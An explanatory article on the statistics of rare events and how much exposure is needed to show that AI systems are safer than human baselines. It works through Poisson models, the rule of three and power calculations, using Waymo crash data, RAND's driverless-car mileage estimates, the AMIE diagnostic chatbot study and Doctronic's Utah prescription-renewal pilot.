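# Statistical power and rare events in showing that an AI system is safer than people

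## Rare errors, human baselines and statistical power

Researchers usually test whether an AI system is safer than people by comparing how often each makes harmful errors over a known amount of activity. Driverless cars are the best-documented case, because companies and public authorities record both miles and crashes. Clinical AI, such as software that reads scans for signs of cancer, is another case. Researchers can compare rates of common errors fairly quickly, but they need longer for rare ones, which include the errors that matter most, such as fatal crashes and missed lethal diseases. An AI system can therefore have a solid record of fewer ordinary accidents than people before anyone knows its rate of fatal ones.

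Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on automated driving systems (ADS), cites a comparison that found Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark after only 7.1 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human in the driver's seat and put the reduction at 82%. It still gave no separate figure for fatal crashes because it had too few miles for a statistically significant result.

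### How often people crash, and how badly

US police grade injuries on a five-letter scale, KABCO: K for a death, A for an incapacitating injury, B for a lesser visible injury, C for a possible injury and O for none. National statistics usually group these grades as property damage only, injury or fatal. The crash counts below come from *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The numbers of vehicles involved come from the National Safety Council, a nonprofit. The rates are the counts divided by the 3.294 trillion miles that Americans drove that year.

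| Severity | Police-reported crashes, 2024 | Crashes per 100 million miles | Vehicles in such crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 4,467,244 | 136 | 237 |
| Injury | 1,676,700 | 51 | 93 |
| Fatal | 36,297 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

For every fatal crash, police recorded about 46 injury crashes and 123 with property damage only. Police never hear about many minor crashes. The National Safety Council, which tries to include them, estimates 13.1 million crashes for the year, compared with 6.2 million in police records.

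The last column is the one to compare with an AI fleet, because a company logs the miles and crashes of its own vehicles. The matching human figure is the number of vehicles in crashes, which counts a two-car collision twice. If left undefined, "the fatal rate" can mean 1.1 fatal crashes, 1.7 vehicles in fatal crashes or 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, all for the same year and roads.

Roughly one person dies in US traffic per 100 million miles driven. The rate fell from 1.19 in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). The latest official estimate, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half* (2026), is 1.02 for January to June 2026, with 16,750 deaths. That half-year figure makes the annual trend look slightly better than it is, because the second half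 of the year is usually deadlier. In 2025, the rate rose from 1.05 at the start of the year to 1.15 at the end.

Waymo reports crashes with "serious injury or worse", a useful middle step between "any injury" and "fatal" that combines the A and K grades. The human benchmark for its cities is 0.21 such crashes per vehicle per million miles, against 3.77 for crashes with any injury. The category deliberately includes deaths, because if a technology turned serious injuries into deaths, a count of serious injuries alone would fall and the technology would look safer than it was.

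Breast screening is a comparable case in medicine, with errors counted per examination rather than per mile. For every 1,000 women screened, radiologists find cancer in roughly five and miss it in about one. Fatal misses are even rarer, since only some missed cancers kill, and those deaths come years later.

### The Poisson model

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an error could occur, and the event rate is the number of events divided by exposure. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for studies that compare driverless cars with people, advises reporting event rates rather than miles between crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the number of crashes over the same distance, but the same gain in miles, from 750,000 to a million, reduces it by only a quarter.

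Suppose a fleet of AI-driven cars has covered 10 million miles with four injury crashes and no fatal crashes. Human drivers on the same roads have one injury crash per million miles and one fatal crash per 50 million, close to the national rates per vehicle. The fleet's injury crash rate is 0.4 per million miles. How much of the gap between 0.4 and 1 could be luck?

The standard tool for this is the Poisson distribution. Cut the exposure into a very large number of small pieces, single yards of road for instance, and give each piece the same tiny chance of a crash, whatever happens in the others. The probability of exactly k crashes in total is then

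P(k) = e^(-m) m^k / k!

where m is the expected number of crashes (the event rate multiplied by the exposure), e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. At the human rate, 10 million miles give m = 10. The formula puts the chance of exactly four injury crashes at 1.9%, and adding the terms for zero to three brings the chance of four or fewer to 2.9%. A fleet that was merely as good as people would look this good about once in 34 tries.

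For fatal crashes, the expected number m at the human rate is only 0.2, so the chance of seeing none is e^(-0.2), or 82%. That chance is 90% for a fleet with half the human fatal rate and still 37% for a fleet with five times the human rate, so all three fleets would quite often have no fatal crashes.

The model assumes that events are independent, so one does not make another more or less likely. Deaths break this assumption because one crash can kill several people. In 2024, 39,254 people died in those 36,297 fatal crashes. Analysts therefore apply the formula to crashes or crashed vehicles. Even crashes can break the assumption in an AI fleet, because the cars share software and one flaw may cause a run of crashes before engineers find it. This is mostly not a problem with human drivers. Clustered events make counts vary more than the formula allows, so any margin of error computed from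 it is too narrow.

The other assumption is a constant rate, which human driving does not have. In NHTSA's quarterly figures from 2014 onward, the death rate ranges from 0.99 to 1.44 per 100 million miles, and in early 2026 the estimate for Mississippi (1.60) was more than three times that for Minnesota (0.47). If crashes remain independent, their total still follows a Poisson distribution, with m equal to the sum of the contributions from each road and season. But the measured rate is then an average that holds only for that particular mix of conditions. For an AI system, the mix also includes software versions. Waymo pools all its releases in most of its analyses because splitting the miles would reduce statistical power.

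### Why precision comes from events and not from miles

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a count of x events has a standard error of about √x, and the estimated rate has a relative error of about 1/√x. More miles of exposure reduce this relative error only by producing more events.

Researchers usually express precision as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated studies, most often 95%. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report that later work often starts from, Kalra and Paddock used the approximation that a 95% interval extends 1.96/√x of the estimate to either side, where x is the number of events observed. Knowing a rate to within 20% therefore takes (1.96/0.2)² events, or about 96. The precision depends on the number of events rather than the miles driven, but a study is much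 less feasible if those 96 events take several billion miles to occur instead of a million.

With fewer than about 30 events the approximation is poor, and exact methods should be used instead. For the fleet with four injury crashes in 10 million miles, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 1.02 per million miles, a ninefold range. When the only concern is that the true rate might be too high, the appropriate measure is the one-sided upper confidence bound, which is the highest rate compatible with the data at the stated confidence level. For this fleet the 95% bound is 0.92 per million miles, the rate at which four or fewer crashes would occur only 5% of the time.

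The one-sided 95% upper bound (0.92) is below the human rate of 1, but the top of the two-sided 95% interval (1.02) is above it. They differ because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the bound puts the full 5% at one end. Kalra and Paddock tested for superiority with the one-sided bound, while Waymo judges significance by two-sided intervals. Four crashes would pass the one-sided test and narrowly fail the two-sided one, which suggests that the evidence is thin.

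The random error in a comparison of two crash rates depends mainly on the smaller event count. The common objection that a few hundred million fleet miles are too few beside the trillions Americans drive each year is therefore mistaken as a point about random error. Waymo showed this with an earlier set of its own data, which had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below the human benchmark. It recalculated the confidence interval as if the human data covered various distances from 10 million miles upward, and the interval barely changed above 100 million. The squared relative error of a ratio of two rates is roughly 1/x + 1/y, where x and y are the two event counts. Waymo's 34 crashes contribute 0.029. The human benchmark implies about 165 crashes in 100 million miles, which add 0.006, and with billions of human miles the added error would be close to zero. More events would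 not show whether the fleet's miles resemble the driving to which someone wants to apply the result.

### False positives, false negatives and power

A false positive here is a finding that the AI system is safer than people when it is not, and a false negative is a failure to find that it is safer when it is. Kalra and Paddock call false positives dangerous, but they also consider false negatives serious, because a false negative could delay a technology that would have prevented harm.

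Researchers normally cap the risk of a false positive at 5%, which limits how many crashes a fleet can have and still be called safer than people. For the example fleet, the limit is four injury crashes in 10 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would pass this test 2.9% of the time. Allowing a fifth crash would raise that to 6.7%, over the cap.

Statistical power is the probability that a fleet that really is safer passes the test, and it depends heavily on how much safer the fleet is. A fleet whose true rate is 80% below the human one passes 95% of the time. At half the human rate, it passes 44% of the time, so a study of this size would miss a halving of injury crashes more often than not. At 10% below the human rate, the power is about 5%, so the study would rarely detect the improvement. Doubling the exposure to 20 million miles moves the threshold to 12 crashes and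 raises the power to detect a halving to 79%, close to the 80% researchers commonly aim for.

No such rule exists for fatal crashes at this mileage. The best possible result is zero, but a fleet no safer than people would achieve it 82% of the time, so treating zero as proof of a lower rate would produce a false positive that often. The study therefore has no power to show a lower fatal rate, even for a fleet that would never kill anyone. The fleet can have a good injury record while its fatal rate remains unknown because the expected count is 10 for injury crashes but only 0.2 for fatal crashes.

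*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported that 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board could reveal moderate-to-large differences in the two mildest of four severity classes, which occur far more often than the severe ones. Waymo now runs a power analysis first and evaluates an outcome once the analysis indicates that a significant difference may be detectable.

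Kalra and Paddock also point out that a study with just enough exposure for the expected result to reach significance has a power of only 50%, because about half of all results will fall short of the expected one by chance. Raising the power to 80% takes about 2.3 times the exposure.

### Four different claims

"Safe enough", "as safe as a person", "safer than a person" and "twice as safe as a person" call for different evidence because each sets a different threshold that the upper confidence bound must fall below. In the example, suppose a regulator sets a fixed limit of 1.5 injury crashes per million miles and a non-inferiority margin of 20% of the human rate, which is how much worse than people a new system may be and still be acceptable. The table gives the strongest claim that each possible result over 10 million miles would support, using one-sided 95% bounds.

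| Injury crashes | Observed rate per million miles | Upper confidence bound | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.44 | Below the fixed limit of 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.18 | No more than 20% worse than people |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.92 | Better than people |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.47 | Better than people by at least half |

In every row, the observed rate is below the human rate of 1, but only the last two rows show that the fleet is safer than people. In the row with four crashes, the fleet had 60% fewer crashes than people would have had. This could be reported as "60% safer", but the data do not establish even a 10% improvement at this confidence level. A statistically significant reduction is only shown to be greater than zero, so claiming a specific size requires testing against that size.

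The reverse mistake is to conclude from a finding of "no significant difference" that the AI system is as safe as people. A small study will find no significant difference between almost any two systems. To show that a system is no worse than people, a study needs a margin set before the data come in, and an upper confidence bound on the system's excess crash rate that falls below that margin. Kalra and Paddock note that this could take fewer miles than a test of superiority if the system is expected to be better than people. Setting the margin requires someone to decide how many extra crashes would be acceptable.

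All of these thresholds except a fixed limit depend on a human baseline, the event rate or accuracy attributed to people. The example treated the human rate as exactly known, as Kalra and Paddock did to get the smallest possible mileage. They listed reasons why it is not: one year's crashes only estimate the underlying rate, many crashes go unreported, and human driving changes from year to year.

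## What a record without failures can prove

The example fleet drove ten million miles without a fatal crash, but that was too few miles to show that its fatal crash rate was low. How much a record without failures can show depends on the zero-failure bound, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate when no failures have occurred. This bound is the simplest to calculate because it depends only on the exposure and the chosen confidence level.

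### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of a failure in every mile, whatever happens in the others. It gets through one mile with probability 1 − F and through n miles with probability (1 − F)^n. To rule out a rate of F with confidence C, the test must be so long that a car with that rate would complete it without failure with a probability of only 1 − C:

(1 − F)^n = 1 − C

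Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

When F is small, ln(1 − F) is approximately −F. At 95% confidence the numerator is ln(0.05), or −2.996, so n is about 3/F. After n miles or patients without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For 100 patients the rule gives 3% and the exact formula gives 2.95%. For 10 patients the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%, so the rule is more cautious than the exact formula in small samples.

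The rule holds only if someone notices every failure. If people notice only half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. This is a minor problem for fatal crashes, which the police rarely miss, but it matters a great deal when patients are harmed at home weeks after using a medical chatbot.

### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock used the formula and 2013 US driving data to calculate how many miles driverless cars would have to drive without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that their failure rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The last column assumes 100 cars driving 24 hours a day at an average of 25 miles per hour.

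| Type of failure | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

The figure of 275 million miles is 3 divided by the death rate per mile, so it changes with the benchmark rate. At the early 2026 rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, it would be 294 million miles. A company that counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes instead of deaths would need only 176 million miles, because the human rate on that measure is higher, at about 1.7 per 100 million miles.

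The confidence level affects the required mileage even more. Kalra and Paddock note that 95% and 99% are widely used but that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components. For the limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement is 64 million miles at 50% confidence, 127 million at 75% and 423 million at 99%. Lower confidence levels require fewer miles because they accept more false positives. At 50% confidence, a fleet whose death rate is exactly at the limit has an even chance of passing. Using the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, as Waymo does, raises the requirement from the one-sided figure of 275 million miles to 338 million.

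### How each death raises the requirement

Kalra and Paddock call the failure-free mileage a lower bound, since real fleets will have failures. They also give a version of the formula for k failures. For rare events, it amounts to finding the expected number of failures m at which k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time, then dividing m by the human death rate to get the mileage. With one death, m solves e^(-m)(1 + m) = 0.05, so m is 4.74. The last two columns show how often a fleet that really is safer would pass each test.

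| Deaths in the test | Expected count m | Miles needed | Pass rate, half the human death rate | Pass rate, one-fifth of the human death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 39% | 87% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million | 46% | 93% |

The first death adds 160 million miles to the requirement, the second 142 million and the third 134 million. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers has a death every 92 million miles on average, so the requirement tends to grow faster than the fleet's mileage. At half the human rate, deaths come every 183 million miles on average, and the fleet's mileage gradually catches up with the requirement.

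A company has to fix the number of deaths it will allow before the test begins. Suppose it plans for 275 million miles, extends the test to 435 million if someone dies, and extends it again to 578 million if there is a second death. A fleet with exactly the human death rate would then have a 9.4% chance of passing at one of the three stages, almost double the intended 5%.

In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra gives 275 million miles without a death as the distance needed to show that a driverless car achieves "at least" the human level of reliability. People often quote the figure more loosely, as the distance that would prove driverless cars safer than people. A slightly longer record without a death would barely pass a one-sided test for a lower death rate, but most fleets that are moderately safer than people would not produce one. A fleet with a death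 rate 20% below the human rate would drive 275 million miles without a death only 9% of the time, compared with 5% for a fleet with the human rate. Kalra and Paddock estimated that reliably detecting a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles.

### The older argument about software

Software engineers faced the same problem long before driverless cars. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses systems such as aircraft flight controls, where the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years for a single computer.

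They also calculated how likely a clean record is to continue. If someone considers all failure rates equally likely beforehand, then after t hours without failure, the probability of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). A program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, unless there is some other reason to trust it.

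Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and considered possible solutions. Engineers can test many copies at once, but even 10,000 computers would need 34 years to accumulate 3 billion hours. Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will almost never fail together, so engineers could test each one to a modest standard and multiply the failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers would also have to test whether the failures are independent, which is just as hard because joint failures are as rare as the events they are trying to rule out. Knight and Leveson had already found evidence against independence in a 1986 experiment. They ran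 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independent programs would.

This arithmetic still holds, but road deaths are a less extreme case than aircraft controls. At 25 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, about 270 times as frequent as the aviation target. Driverless cars also accumulate miles quickly once companies release them in large numbers. Kalra calculated in her commentary that 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in about six weeks, and concluded that "widespread deployment will be the true test". By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered almost that distance, with 271.3 million driverless miles. The 1993 objection was to claims made before release, and Waymo has not overcome it, because it got most of its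 evidence by carrying passengers on public roads. Pooling those miles also assumes that no software update made the cars more dangerous, whereas a strict application of the bound would restart the count with each new version.

Other replies try to reduce the required mileage. Bayesian methods do this by also using evidence from outside the test, if that evidence is sound. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND report, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will protect people whoever is driving. Reading from RAND's graph, he estimated that this would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

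Driving 1.6 million miles is practical, but that distance is enough to show that a system matches the human crash rate only if it has no crashes. Crashes are common enough that a clean record is unlikely. Google's test fleet had already had 11 in 1.3 million miles. Even if only the four serious enough to be reported to California's motor vehicle department are counted, the requirement rises to 4.8 million miles. A low crash rate also would not show how many of the remaining crashes are deadly.

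### One hundred patients without a safety stop

Medical AI systems have much shorter records. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. The study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care clinic in Boston. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and their clinician could read the transcript before seeing them.

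A doctor watched every chat live through screen sharing and had instructions to interrupt if someone was at risk of harm, the chat caused serious distress, what AMIE was saying could cause clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. One hundred patients completed a chat, and the doctors did not stop any of the chats. The upper bound on the rate of safety stops is therefore 3%, or about one patient in 34.

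Even this bound assumes that AMIE was the same system throughout. After 50 encounters, the researchers replaced its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the chats were lagging. They expected little loss of performance, but each model was used with about 50 patients, which gives a bound of 5.8% for either one alone.

A safety stop is also a narrow definition of failure. Three times, a supervisor spoke to the patient without stopping the chat: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation had yet to happen. Counting these as failures gives an observed rate of 3% and an upper bound of 7.6%. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses also left out the final diagnosis in 10 of the 98 cases the researchers analyzed, and none of these omissions led to a stop.

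The patients were at relatively low risk because clinic staff had already judged that they did not need emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Each participant spoke to the supervising doctor after the chat and nearly all saw a clinician within days, so errors had little chance to cause harm. The bound applies to AMIE under those conditions and provides very little evidence about how safe the same chatbot would be for people using it on their own.

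Brodeur and colleagues chose the sample size for feasibility, and 100 patients was reasonable for that purpose. Showing that safety stops occur in fewer than one chat in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients without a stop. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period, so enrolling 3,000 patients would take well over a year even if every patient took part.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

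In January 2026, Utah began letting residents renew prescriptions through an AI service from Doctronic, under a state program that waives certain rules for companies testing new technology. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, 191 medicines are eligible. The AI asks about the patient's medical history and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

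The pilot removes human review in stages. According to Healthesystems, doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and check those for the next 1,000 patients afterward. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that these numbers apply separately to each group of medicines. If the first 250 cases in a group produced no harmful decisions, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and the first stage can provide no stronger evidence of safety before prescriptions start going out without prior review. A perfect record over all 1,250 would lower the bound to 0.24%. Fierce Healthcare, however, reports that doctors check only 10% of cases in the second stage. That would be about 100 of the 1,000 patients, so a perfect second stage would add much less evidence.

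About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic has since said that there were no adverse events. This record covers few cases. Nonalgorithmic, citing data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, reports 2,317 renewal requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. No adverse events in 600 renewals would put the upper bound on their rate at 0.5%, or one in 200, and fewer renewals would put it higher. If serious harm from a bad renewal is as rare as one in 10,000, showing that the AI stays below this rate would take about 30,000 renewals without harm, or more than 37 years at the pace of those nine months.

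Doctors were also still reviewing every order as late as July, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), so for much of this experience, the absence of adverse events is evidence about the AI and a doctor working together. The state relies on reports from Doctronic and the public, so some harm may have gone unrecorded, which would raise the bound further.

The reviewers' decisions are more informative, and by this measure the record does contain failures. In 13 cases flagged for safety concerns, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. Nonalgorithmic does not give the number of renewals the doctors reviewed. If they reviewed 600, the observed rate of disagreement is 2.2%, with an upper bound of 3.4%. If they reviewed all 2,317 requests, the figures are 0.6% and 0.9%. A disagreement does not mean that a patient was injured, and in the early months Doctronic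 rated the disputed cases it reported as minor-to-moderate risk at most.

Checking whether doctors agree with the AI can also fail to catch errors caused by incomplete information. In the first five months, the first reviewer agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and at least one of two reviewers agreed with 97%. But Fierce Healthcare explains that the reviewers judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, require blood tests for safe use, and researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic found no public evidence that the system can see laboratory results. If an abnormal result is missing from the file, the AI and both doctors may approve the same unsafe renewal.

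Doctronic also had a record without failures from before the pilot. Its page *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* cites a study of 500 patient encounters with "zero clinical hallucinations" and 99.2% agreement with Doctronic's treatment plans. The upper bound on the hallucination rate is 0.6%. The 99.2% implies four disagreements, so the upper bound on the disagreement rate is 1.8%.

### When a clean record supports a comparison with people

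A record without failures supports the conclusion that an AI system is safer than people only if people would probably have failed during the same exposure. By the rule of three, the record supports that conclusion at 95% confidence if the human failure rate multiplied by the exposure is at least 3.

Google's early test fleet had no deaths in 1.3 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to cause 0.014 deaths over that distance, so almost any group of drivers would have had the same record. The upper bound on the fleet's death rate was 230 per 100 million miles, 211 times the human rate.

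The check cannot be done for AMIE or Doctronic, because nobody has measured the human rate. Brodeur and colleagues compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of clinicians, but they had no group of patients who chatted with a human doctor while a supervisor watched for the same four reasons to stop. Such a group might well have had no stops in 100 chats either. For Doctronic, Utah officials report in state slides that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. This compares the AI with people, but it measures agreement about renewals rather than harm. Comparing harm would require following patients as closely after doctors' ordinary renewals as after the AI's.

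## How much exposure is needed to show a lower error rate

Any driverless fleet that drives far enough will probably be involved in a death. Its operator then has to show that human drivers would have caused more deaths over the same distance. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles this comparison takes, and how many it takes to measure the fleet's death rate alone. Both can take billions of miles, but a safer fleet needs fewer miles for the comparison and more for the measurement.

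### Measuring a rate to within 20%

At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record the 96 deaths needed for this precision. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive that far. The same precision requires 125 million miles for reported injuries and 51 million for reported crashes.

A safer fleet has to drive more miles to reach 96 deaths. If its death rate were 80% below the human one, it would need 44 billion miles. Deciding whether the fleet is safer than people doesn't require estimating its death rate to within 20%. That rate would be 0.22 per 100 million miles, so 20% of it is about 0.04, while the gap between the fleet and human drivers is 0.87.

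### RAND's formula for a comparison

Let λ_0 be the human death rate per mile and λ_alt the fleet's true rate. Over n miles, human drivers would cause nλ_0 deaths on average and the fleet nλ_alt, with a standard deviation of √(nλ_alt) around the fleet's figure. For the test to have a good chance of success, the gap between the two averages must cover two allowances for luck:

n(λ_0 − λ_alt) = (z_α + z_β) √(nλ_alt)

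The term z_α limits false positives and is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The term z_β sets the statistical power and is 0 for 50% power or 0.842 for 80%. Solving for n gives

n = λ_alt [(z_α + z_β) / (λ_0 − λ_alt)]²

For a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one, λ_alt is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula gives 5 billion miles at 50% power and 11 billion at 80%. The same 100 cars would take about 225 years to drive 5 billion miles and 518 years to drive 11 billion.

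The required exposure rises steeply as the improvement shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two error rates. Detecting a 5% improvement with 80% power takes 215 billion miles, 19 times as many as detecting a 20% improvement.

Showing a lower rate takes far less driving when the events are more frequent. Kalra and Paddock calculate that detecting a 20% improvement with 80% power takes 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Waymo had exceeded both distances by June 2026.

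The three distances for a 20% improvement differ only because some events are rarer than others. Over each distance, human drivers would have about 124 events and the fleet about 99. Dividing 124 by the human rate therefore gives the exposure needed for any kind of error. If radiologists miss one cancer per 1,000 women screened, showing that an AI system misses 20% fewer would require screening about 124,000 women, assuming the radiologists' rate is known exactly.

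These figures are for a one-sided test. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, planned for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Using a two-sided test replaces 1.645 with 1.96, which raises every requirement by 27%, so the 11 billion miles become about 14 billion.

### Where the formula fails

The formula approximates the number of deaths with a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. A comparison with an exact Poisson test shows that this works for large counts but not for small ones. For a given distance, the exact test uses the largest number of deaths that a fleet with the human rate would stay within no more than 5% of the time. The distance required is the shortest at which a safer fleet would stay within that limit at least 80% of the time.

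| True reduction in death rate | Miles by the formula | Fleet deaths expected over that distance | Miles by an exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | 2,200 | 222 billion |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 99 | 12.9 billion |
| 50% | 1.13 billion | 6 | 1.78 billion |
| 80% | 177 million | 0.4 | 578 million |

The formula's mileage is only 3% too low for a 5% improvement, but for an 80% improvement the exact test requires more than three times as many miles as the formula's 177 million. Even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million miles to show that it is safer than people. Human drivers would cause an average of only 1.9 deaths over 177 million miles, so a fleet no safer than people would have none 14% of the time. Because that chance is above 5%, no result over that distance could pass a test at the 5% level, so the power is zero instead of 80%.

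The normal approximation is unreliable for small counts because it estimates random variation from the fleet's own count. With x deaths, the approximate upper confidence bound on the expected number is x + 1.645√x. For 100 deaths this gives 116, close to the exact 118. For one death it gives 2.6 instead of 4.7. For zero deaths it gives zero, so one mile without a death would be enough to show that a fleet's death rate is zero.

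The approximation needs at least about 30 expected deaths. At 80% power, the fleet's expected deaths exceed that minimum only for improvements of up to about 31%, but Kalra and Paddock plot the formula's results for much larger improvements. Their practical conclusion still holds, because 100 cars would take 26 years to drive the 578 million miles required for the exact test.

This is the same test as the earlier one that allows two deaths. Its power is somewhat above 80%, but would fall below 80% if the test allowed only one death.

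### Does an exact method reduce billions of miles to millions?

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Young proposed an exact method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The method required only millions of miles in California, the United States and China, but 1.9 billion in Sweden, where human drivers have very few fatal crashes.

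Young is right about small counts, but correcting the approximation increases the mileage in every row of the table above. Young's requirement falls to millions of miles because the target is different: "Vision Zero", a fleet with almost no fatal crashes. The method finds the distance at which such a fleet's upper confidence bound drops below the human rate. RAND's 5 billion miles are for a fleet only 20% better than people. For a fleet without deaths, RAND's figure is 275 million miles.

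Young's exact method, the "mid-P" version, lowers the figure further because it counts only half the probability of the observed result. If a fleet has no deaths and the human rate is known to be 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this method would require 211 million miles instead of 275 million. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would then pass 10% of the time, twice the usual limit.

### Comparing two counts

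The calculations so far treat the human rate as known. In practice, researchers have two counts: x crashes in n_1 fleet miles and y crashes in n_2 human miles. A standard exact method, which Waymo's *Safety Impact* uses for its percentage reductions, starts from the total number of crashes, x + y. If the fleet and human drivers crash at the same rate, the chance that any given crash belongs to the fleet is the fleet's share of the miles:

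p = n_1 / (n_1 + n_2)

The common crash rate does not appear in this expression, so the method does not require it. Given a total of x + y crashes, the number of fleet crashes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in x + y tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The method is called conditional because it treats the total as fixed.

The example fleet had four injury crashes in 10 million miles. Suppose human drivers had 10 in another 10 million miles. If the two rates were equal, each of the 14 crashes would be equally likely to belong to either group, and the probability of the fleet having four or fewer would be 9.0%, so the difference is not significant. The probability was 2.9% when the human rate was treated as known to be exactly one crash per million miles.

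More human data closes most of that gap. With 100 crashes in 100 million human miles, the probability is 3.5%, and with 1,000 crashes in a billion miles it is 3.0%. A trillion miles could lower it only to 2.9%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the fleet's four crashes.

The ratio R of the fleet's crash rate to the human rate measures the size of the difference. The fleet's expected share of the crashes is Rn_1 / (Rn_1 + n_2), so a confidence interval for that share gives one for R.

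National data on human drivers is plentiful, but matching it closely to the fleet's operating conditions can leave few crashes to count. One city's data for one year, limited to certain roads, may include only a few dozen fatal crashes. The human count then adds noticeable error to the comparison, so researchers have to weigh a closer match against a more precise rate.

Medical trials often have two groups of similar size, which means they need many more participants. In the screening example, showing 20% fewer missed cancers would take about 278,000 women in each group, instead of 124,000 in the AI group alone.

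### What raises the requirement

Kalra and Paddock argue that treating the human rate as uncertain would require even more miles. Errors that do not shrink with more data, such as a wrong estimate of unreported crashes, matter more than chance variation. If such errors give the human rate a standard error of 10%, the power to detect a 20% improvement cannot exceed roughly 70%, however far the fleet drives. The same uncertainty would hardly affect the power to detect an 80% reduction.

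Counting only severe crashes reduces the problem of underreporting, but Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger point out in *Rise of the machines* (2026) that it also leaves far fewer crashes to count in both groups.

If shared software flaws cause crashes to cluster, doubling the variance of the crash count, the required exposure also roughly doubles. A fleet would then need more than 20 billion miles, instead of 11 billion, to show a 20% lower death rate.

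A lower crash rate across a whole fleet does not show that the fleet is safer in every city or for every type of crash. Showing the same improvement separately in five equally risky cities takes five times the total mileage needed to show it for the fleet as a whole. Even a large fleet can have few events in a subgroup. For example, Waymo lists nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected at the human rate, and the difference is not statistically significant.

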